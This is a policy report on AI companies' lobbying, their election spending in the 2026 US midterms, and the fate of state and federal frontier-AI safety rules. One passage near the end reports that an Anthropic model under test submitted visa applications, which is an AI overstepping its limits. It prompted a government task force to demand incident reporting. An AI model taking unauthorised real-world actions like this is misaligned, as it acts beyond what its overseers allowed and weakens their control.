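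Public testing bodies have much smaller budgets. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it created its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American equivalent in 2024. The EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, according to Chatham House, but this has to cover far more than testing frontier models. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and operating loss of $567 million imply operating costs of about $190 million a day, so the British institute's first two years of funding would cover about 17 hours of Anthropic's operations.

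The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because testing a model costs much less than building one. Aviation inspectors can work without an airline's budget, but they need qualified staff and the legal right to examine aircraft. Most AI regulators have too few qualified staff and too little legal authority to examine models.

### What each company wants

The companies agree on some things and fight over others, and their preferences tend to match their businesses.

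**Andreessen Horowitz** wants few rules on AI development and a single national standard instead of separate state laws. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups. The firm profits when the companies it owns shares in grow quickly, and these include large companies as well as small ones.

OpenAI's position on regulation has shifted. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models. In March 2025 the company asked the White House to shield developers from state laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. Overriding state laws this way is called preemption. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) links OpenAI to super PAC spending against state AI rules.

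**Google, Microsoft and Meta** also push for broad preemption, according to *653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* by Tech Oversight Project, which opposes preemption. The group treats the three companies much alike, but their concerns differ. Google told the White House in 2025 that it wanted to keep training models on copyrighted material. Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models in 2023, when it was already OpenAI's main backer. Meta, whose social networks have many young users, lobbies on child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy.

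**Nvidia** mainly wants the freedom to sell its chips abroad. Rules on models affect it less directly, although anything that reduces training also reduces demand for chips.

**Anthropic** wants more regulation of frontier models than the other companies do, and backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. It also supports chip export controls, which benefit it commercially too.

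"National standard" can describe a federal law that replaces state rules with strict testing or one that replaces them with almost nothing. The first would satisfy Anthropic's main demand and might satisfy companies that simply want one set of rules, but a16z would much prefer the second.

### Anthropic's testing proposal and the entrenchment objection

In June 2026 Anthropic called for binding regulation that goes beyond transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground if they are unsafe. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that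 the government authorises and inspects. The government could block the release of any model that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

Amodei says Anthropic supported only transparency laws in 2025 because the risks were not yet clear and detailed rules might have missed them. He now considers the risks clear, citing the hacking abilities of his company's Mythos model.

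Critics suspect that AI companies also have a commercial motive for supporting regulation. Earle quotes James Lewis, a former US diplomat, as saying of Anthropic, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in 2023, borrowing the economist Bruce Yandle's image of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally. Andreessen compared AI executives who asked for regulation to the bootleggers. He had a financial stake too, as an investor in companies that such rules would cover.

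The objection has a sound economic basis. Testing costs do not shrink with the size of the company. If tests and audits cost $10 million per model, a company with Anthropic's revenue would earn that in under two hours, but a startup might have to raise money to pay for it. Established developers can also help design the tests around their own methods, and they can more easily wait for a result. Companies that release open-weight models would be at a further disadvantage, because Amodei wants governments to be able to reverse a dangerous release, which is possible for a hosted model like Anthropic's but not for downloaded weights. That difference is a reason to test open-weight models more carefully, but it also suits Anthropic's business.

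The main reply is that a high compute threshold would exempt small companies. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours by the earlier calculation, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A company that can afford that could probably find another $10 million for testing. Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block models only over the four dangers, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The rule would apply to Anthropic too, and with $895.4 billion of computing to pay for, the company could lose a great deal if a regulator delayed one of its models.

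None of this shows what Anthropic's motives are, but a rule can be worth having even if the company proposing it would profit, just as the bootleggers' support did not make the Baptists wrong about alcohol. The more practical concern is that small companies could lose their exemption, since a regulator may have to lower the threshold as dangerous abilities come to need less computing. At 10^24 operations, a training run would cost about $1.4 million, so $10 million of tests would cost about seven times as much.

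## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 US elections?

AI companies, executives and investors also tried to influence who would sit in the next Congress. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, the technology writer Molly White (2026) counted $79 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Most of it came from two networks that wanted different laws. Their candidates usually won in safe seats and lost most of the close races in November, but wins and losses are a poor measure of what the money achieved.

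### Who paid

Like Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future wants light national rules in place of state laws. The network launched in August 2025 and has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). This is probably the same $50 million that other accounts attribute to their firm. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) also lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity as donors. The donors named in news stories include OpenAI's president and investors but not the company itself, although the stories often call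 this OpenAI's money.

On the other side, the nonprofit Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors, works with three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its gifts to the nonprofit, which it made on condition that the money not go to elections. The condition may have little practical effect, because if Anthropic's money pays for public education about AI, the nonprofit can send other donors' money to the super PACs. It gave Jobs and Democracy nearly $10 million between April and June. Anthropic's Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First PAC, and employees of Google and OpenAI also contributed, Axios reports in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

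Several smaller groups also took part. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, funded You Can Push Back, which supports AI regulation. Tech workers back the Guardrails Alliance, which supports stricter AI rules and opposes candidates supported by AI billionaires. A conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent on Republican Senate candidates.

Meta concentrated on the states. The Texas Tribune reported that a committee Meta backs spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries, including legislative races. Meta owns data centres in Texas, and legislative leaders there plan to take up in 2027 the water and power that such sites use. Meta also funds committees in California, one of them with Google, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). White's $79 million excludes this spending because it covers only federal races. It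 also excludes most of the more than $400 million that Elon Musk gave during the midterms. Musk's company SpaceX develops the Grok models, but he has many other political interests.

### What the advertisements were about

Leading the Future says it supports candidates who want national AI rules. Public First Action asks candidates to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, preserve states' power to regulate AI, and require developers of advanced models to tell the authorities about their plans in advance. Its head, Brad Carson, told CNBC he could accept a federal law that overrides state laws if it were comprehensive.

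The two networks' television and digital ads largely avoided AI (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*), so voters would have learned little about these demands from them. American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior", and its ad mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". In Illinois's Democratic primaries, AI and crypto groups ran ads about fighting Trump and often lost (Fortune, 2026).

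Polls may explain why the committees ran ads on topics other than AI. An NBC poll in March found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but in a separate survey AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance. A committee that wants light regulation therefore gains little by reminding voters of AI, and one that wants strict regulation can find topics they care about more. A candidate who wins with ads about Trump has no mandate from voters on AI but still knows who paid for the ads.

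### Pledges, receipts and spending

Published totals for the same network can differ by tens of millions of dollars because they count different things. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but filings showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The larger figure may include unpaid pledges or gifts to affiliated groups not covered by those filings.

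| What the figure counts | Leading the Future | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraising total the group announced | More than $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Receipts of the main super PAC | $50.8 million in 2025; $25 million in January to March 2026 | $3.4 million in April to June 2026 |
| Transfers to affiliates, April to June 2026 | $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission | $3.3 million from Public First PAC and nearly $10 million from the nonprofit, both to Jobs and Democracy |
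| Spending on congressional races by the end of June | More than $24 million | $20 million |
| Cash left | Just over $20 million after the election | $494,000 in Public First PAC at the end of June |

The $140 million comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Adding the rows together would count some money more than once. A dollar that Andreessen gives to Leading the Future appears again when Think Big receives it and a third time when Think Big buys an ad. White explains this problem in *Tech Influence Watch*, her database of this spending.

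The best single figure for AI money spent over the whole campaign is $79 million. About two-thirds of the $250 million reported in many headlines came from the cryptocurrency industry. White also found that $50.2 million of the AI money helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. That split does not mean that AI donors wanted a Democratic Congress, because about $27 million of the total went to a single Democratic primary in Manhattan.

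### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly and a former Palantir employee, co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. The district votes so heavily Democratic that whoever won the primary on 23 June 2026 was almost certain to go to Congress.

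Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Unusually for this campaign, one early ad was about AI policy. In it, the network warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork". The network later supported the final RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul had weakened before signing. According to CNBC, the network still opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

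Groups that favour regulation spent about $19 million supporting Bores, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Stan attributes about $15 million to Public First. Most of the difference is probably Larsen's money, since he had pledged $3.5 million, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

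Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind Micah Lasher, who won with 39%. Leading the Future had kept Bores out of Congress, but Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a moratorium on building data centres. No AI company had spent heavily on Lasher, and in his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

The attacks may have defeated Bores, who lost by only a few thousand votes. But observers had expected Lasher to win, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him close to winning. The $19 million spent in Bores's favour could explain the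 same rise, and Calvin has an interest in showing that attacks on supporters of regulation backfire. The attacks could also have helped Bores at first by making him famous and then lost him some votes at the end, and one race isn't enough to separate these effects.

### Safe seats and competitive seats

A super PAC can have a high win rate without changing any results. If it backs 80 candidates who are certain to win and 20 who each have a 50% chance, it can expect about 90 winners even if its money has no effect.

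Fairshake, the main crypto network, said it had backed the winning side in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the competitive races from the rest. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which it was the clear or likely favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, little better than chance. (White's categories cover 92 races, one fewer than Fairshake's count.) White counts a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report, an independent forecaster, rates it a toss-up or only leaning towards one party. For primaries she uses polls. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to losing sides.

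The same caution applies to the AI networks' primary records, because some of their candidates were already strong. By early July, Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of their 26 completed primaries, and Public First's had won ten of 11. But Fox News reported that Leading the Future planned to support Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa, who were both running in reliably Republican districts with Trump's endorsement.

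Money probably matters most in open primaries, where voters know little about the candidates and cannot choose by party. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober in his crowded Texas primary, which he won. Influence is more plausible here than in most of the networks' other wins, although nobody knows how he would have done without the ads.

### The close races in November

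The AI networks mostly stayed out of competitive races in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to these races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI and its data centres were. Leading the Future may also have wanted to save money for later elections.

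AI money went into nine competitive races that White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) listed as decided by 4 November. The sums and results below come from the same source, and some of the money dates from the primaries.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Winner | Did the spenders' side win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Annie Andrews (Democrat) | No |
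| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) | No |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Troy Jackson (Democrat) | No |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Josh Turek (Democrat) | No |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican) | Adam Hamilton (Democrat) | No |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), in the primary | Pete Ricketts | Yes |
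| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Shomari Figures (Democrat) | No |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary; $612,000 against her in November | Don Davis (Democrat) | Only the group that opposed Buckhout |
| Colorado, 8th District | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat), in the primary; $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel | Yes |

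About $7.6 million went to the losing side in these races and $2.5 million to the winning side. More than half of the $7.6 million was spent in South Carolina, where Stan puts Leading the Future's spending higher, at $4.8 million. The race in Montana's 1st District, where American Mission spent $590,428 on Flint, was still too close to call on 4 November.

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. The Republican candidate lost eight of the nine races, regardless of which AI network had helped. Public First's candidate lost in Alabama even though Public First wants stricter rules. Friedman (2026), in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, reports that Democrats won at least seven Senate seats from Republicans and, by NBC's projection, at least 258 of the 435 House seats. A few hundred thousand dollars of advertising was unlikely to save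 a candidate from a swing that large.

AI money may still have hurt some candidates. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that day. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with ads about holding technology companies to account, whereas the group found only two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. One of the 2026 ads attacked Buckhout for her support from AI super PACs. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry, and its broad category includes ads about data centres, child safety and Musk's donations. The ads show that Democratic campaigns expected the subject to win votes, but they aren't evidence that it did.

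### Does the threat of spending deter legislators?

Election results would not show any influence that worked through fear. If a legislator drops an AI bill to avoid an $8 million attack, the super PAC gets what it wants without spending the money. Bores warned that the campaign against him would deter others. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Ian Vandewalker, a campaign finance expert at New York University, told the Texas Tribune that policymakers may be afraid to anger the industry.

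These are informed predictions. None of the three names a legislator who abandoned an AI bill because of a super PAC, and such a legislator would have little reason to admit it. The best evidence comes from crypto. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024 and claimed credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Congress then passed a major stablecoin law that the industry wanted. Fear of Fairshake may have helped the law pass, but President Trump also supported the industry and his party controlled Congress. In 2026 Brown won a Senate seat despite $64 million of crypto spending against him, which makes the threat of such spending less frightening.

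Some politicians were not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PACs during his campaign and won a state Senate seat. El-Sayed called for a federal AI agency and a ban on superintelligence, and won in Michigan. But politicians who speak out are the least likely to have been frightened, so their success is weak evidence about colleagues who kept quiet.

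The split within the industry should also weaken the threat. Supporters of regulation spent more than twice as much helping Bores as Leading the Future spent attacking him, and another legislator might hope for similar help. But few could count on $19 million. Candidates for state legislatures usually run on much smaller budgets, so the $1.2 million that Meta's committee spent in Texas could decide several legislative primaries, though it would be minor in a Senate race. If AI money deters lawmakers, it may deter state legislators most, and most American AI laws have begun in the states.

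## Which US rules did industry weaken or block, and which passed anyway?

Since 2024 the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have passed four bills on the safety of frontier models. Governors vetoed one and signed the other three after lawmakers had softened some of the terms. In Washington the industry has had more success with the president than with Congress, which has so far refused to override state laws.

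Lobbyists contact officials about nearly every AI bill, so a bill that was weakened after lobbying may have been weakened for another reason. Industry influence is more likely when the final text closely follows a company's request, or when an official changed position right after hearing from the industry and nothing else explains the change.

### California's veto and its second attempt

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to test for catastrophic harms, such as help with mass-casualty weapons, and be able to shut a model down completely. They would have had to certify their compliance to a new state agency each year, under penalty of perjury. The attorney general could have sued a negligent developer before anyone was hurt.

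OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes in July, and in August Wiener made several of them. He dropped the agency and the perjury penalty and narrowed the power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic's Dario Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The amendments are good evidence of influence because they followed the company's written requests.

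Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway on 29 September 2024, and his reasons are harder to establish. He wrote that it singled out models by size and cost, even when no one used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. Some opponents, including academics who feared the bill would harm research on open-weight models, had no obvious stake in the companies. Newsom also signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, so he did not oppose AI rules in general.

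But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses the 10^26 threshold to select models, so his objection to size can't have been decisive by itself. A bigger difference between the two bills is that SB 53 does not make developers liable for catastrophes. Newsom also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor may want to keep them there even without lobbying, as Lindblom would have predicted. Lobbying probably contributed to the veto, but it is unclear whether Newsom would have signed the bill without it.

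State legislators turned from liability to transparency partly because of the fight over SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. An earlier version also required independent audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement in September 2025. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead.

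City & State (2025), a magazine on New York politics, attributes significant changes in SB 53 to pressure from AI developers. The removal of the audits fits that account. The experts Newsom commissioned after the veto favoured outside verification, so their advice does not explain the removal. Wiener may simply have feared a second veto, but the first veto had given him reason to think that Newsom would listen to the companies.

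### New York borrows California's text

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law has no such prohibition, and its maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million.

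Governor Kathy Hochul got these changes through a chapter amendment, in which a New York governor agrees to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it immediately afterwards. Legislators have to choose between a weaker law and a likely veto. City & State reported that Hochul's opening offer copied California's SB 53 almost word for word. The sponsors won back a few stronger terms, including a requirement that developers report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

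Hochul wrote in a memorandum that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That objection could justify clearer definitions but hardly a 90% cut in the fines. Her wish to match California explains the cut better, and she publicly praised the law for creating a "unified benchmark", as Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Many companies also wanted New York to match California. The New York Law Journal (2025) says technology companies "aggressively asserted" the views that led her to temper the bill.

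Lobbying therefore probably caused much of the weakening of New York's law, though some of that lobbying happened in California. Developers had already helped soften California's SB 53, and Hochul brought those concessions into New York's law when she used SB 53 as her model.

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, which has caused some confusion about the start date. The duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

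### Illinois restores the audits

Illinois went further than California and New York in July 2026. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. Neither of the other two states requires this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Developers must publish redacted audit reports. They must also report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

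The industry was divided over the Illinois bill. OpenAI and Anthropic backed it, while the trade group Chamber of Progress called its audit rules "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. Companies still influenced the details. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and a group called Secure AI. These amendments specified who may audit, what an audit must cover and how auditors must protect trade secrets. Other amendments delayed the main duties by a year and stated that the bill gives private citizens no right to sue.

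Some of these changes made the law stronger, since an audit rule is of little use if anyone can call themselves an auditor. The delay and the bar on private lawsuits more clearly helped developers, but there is no public evidence that a particular company obtained them.

The bill was easier to pass because two leading developers supported it and because it came soon after Anthropic disclosed Mythos. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate after that announcement, especially among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing such risks. Illinois legislators approved audits less than a year after California's sponsor had dropped them.

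Illinois's frontier AI safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when developers must start filing disclosure statements and protecting whistleblowers, but the duties to have a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Some accounts mistakenly give 2028 as the effective date of the whole law.

| Bill | Lost or softened along the way | What remained | Outcome | Duties begin |
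|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | New agency, perjury penalty, most suits before harm | Testing, shutdown ability, yearly audits, liability | Vetoed, September 2024 | Never |
| SB 53, California | Audits from 2030 | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Signed, September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Ban on unreasonably risky releases, 90% of the maximum fines | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports | Signed, December 2025; amended, March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
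| SB 315, Illinois | One year's delay, no private suits | Much the same as SB 53, plus yearly audits | Signed, July 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits, 1 January 2028 |

### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz supported the ban. Senate rules restrict what a budget bill may contain, so the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the ban as a funding condition. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explained that states would have had to comply to receive federal broadband grants.

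On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed the day before and even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter, voted for removal once the ban was sure to fail. But the industry had clearly failed to save the ban, which Republican governors, attorneys general from both parties and child-safety campaigners had all fought.

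State officials were already organised and had a strong reason to oppose the ban, because it would have taken away their own powers. Belief in states' rights mattered too, particularly among Republicans who otherwise disliked regulation. Olson's theory would have predicted an easier win for the companies, since each citizen had little at stake.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and failed. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the agencies have to persuade judges or withhold federal money from states. According to the law firm Pillsbury,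 the Justice Department has joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law, which deals with algorithmic discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

Andreessen Horowitz reportedly helped shape the order, but the administration also had its own reasons. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes federal opposition to state laws to a fear that overregulation would hold back AI development. Sriram Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner, was advising the White House at the time, so the administration's convictions are hard to separate from industry influence here.

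In a March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress for a federal law to replace burdensome state ones. It also asked for measures on other subjects, such as support for creators, free speech and workers' skills (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). Congress did not pass such a law.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the next attempt by publishing a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. It would have temporarily displaced some state AI laws, possibly including all three on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It offered more in return than the previous attempt, because developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, as they must under the state laws.

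The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the draft bill. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought its preemption clause was broad enough to make the whole bill harmful.

The sponsors narrowed that clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The narrower clause would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to it in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Trahan's revised version in November made the federal rules a minimum that states may exceed.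 Public opposition probably drove the July change. The November change may owe as much to Obernolte not having signed on to the new bill and to the Democrats' recent election win.

### The executive order on testing

Trump was due to sign an executive order on testing frontier models on 21 May 2026, but called off the signing hours beforehand. He signed a revised version on 2 June. Testing was already voluntary in the earlier draft, published in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which included a clause stating that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats that clause. The draft therefore contradicts reports, such as The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive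 order*, that mandatory 90-day testing became voluntary 30-day testing.

Under both texts, federal agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-making, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government early access, and the two together choose which "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, will get the model next. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with the model before those partners received it, and the signed order allows up to 30. The test covers only cyber abilities, so being able to help design a pathogen would not make a model "covered".

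The evidence that industry influenced the delay is fairly direct. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, reportedly took companies' concerns to Trump the night before the signing. He argued that reviews could slow American companies and help China, and that a voluntary system might become compulsory. The next morning Trump told reporters that the order "gets in the way" of America's lead over China. Another report attributed the cancellation to the top AI executives being unable to attend the ceremony.

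In this case, Sacks used fear of China to lobby Trump, although fear of China and lobbying are often presented as competing explanations for weak rules. He could use this argument because Trump already believed that the United States was in a race. Trump might have hesitated even without Sacks, but the timing suggests that the conversation mattered.

It achieved little, however. Some in the industry had wanted a 14-day limit and did not get it. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, calls the shorter period a "minor win" for the industry and finds the rest substantially unchanged. The firm's managing director Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war". Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservative leaders had pushed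 the other way, urging the president to sign.

### What has happened since the order

The White House finished the testing framework on 3 August but did not disclose its metrics or when companies would begin using it (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Only selected companies would see the details (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). It is reasonable to keep the hacking tests secret, since a published test might help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. Keeping the participants secret is harder to justify, because outsiders then can't tell whether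 a company that praises the scheme has submitted anything to it.

At the end of September, Trump signed another voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work in October under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

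The task force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). It told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the month, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also choose and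 pay their own auditors.

"Voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies, though. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. A company that refuses the government's requests has to consider how else the government could act against it, and the Commerce Department has already used export controls against Anthropic's models. A president who relies on pressure can act quickly, but can also favour some companies or stop making requests, and nobody could go to court to make him continue.

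### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed replacing this arrangement with law. By early December 2026 there were three serious bills on frontier models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
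| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over release | Government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | Government can block a model, before internal use as well as release |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required for each advanced model | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

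The **MONITOR Act** puts the burden on the developer by keeping a model off the market until the regulator approves it. The **FRONTIER Act** allows a model on the market unless the government acts to stop it, so an understaffed regulator would tend to let models through. Under MONITOR, understaffing would hold models back, which is one reason companies might fight that act harder.

The **SAFE AI Act** would have government evaluators test models before a company used them internally, when rules tied to the market do not yet apply. The bill would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but see timing as its biggest problem. The government could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most of the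 other measures would take 18 months to start.

The industry may still have its influence over Congress. A single member can introduce a strong bill, and companies usually focus on bills that look likely to pass. SB 1047 was also strong when Wiener introduced it. Developers are also offering alternatives. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the July version of the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public call in June for the government to have the power to block models.

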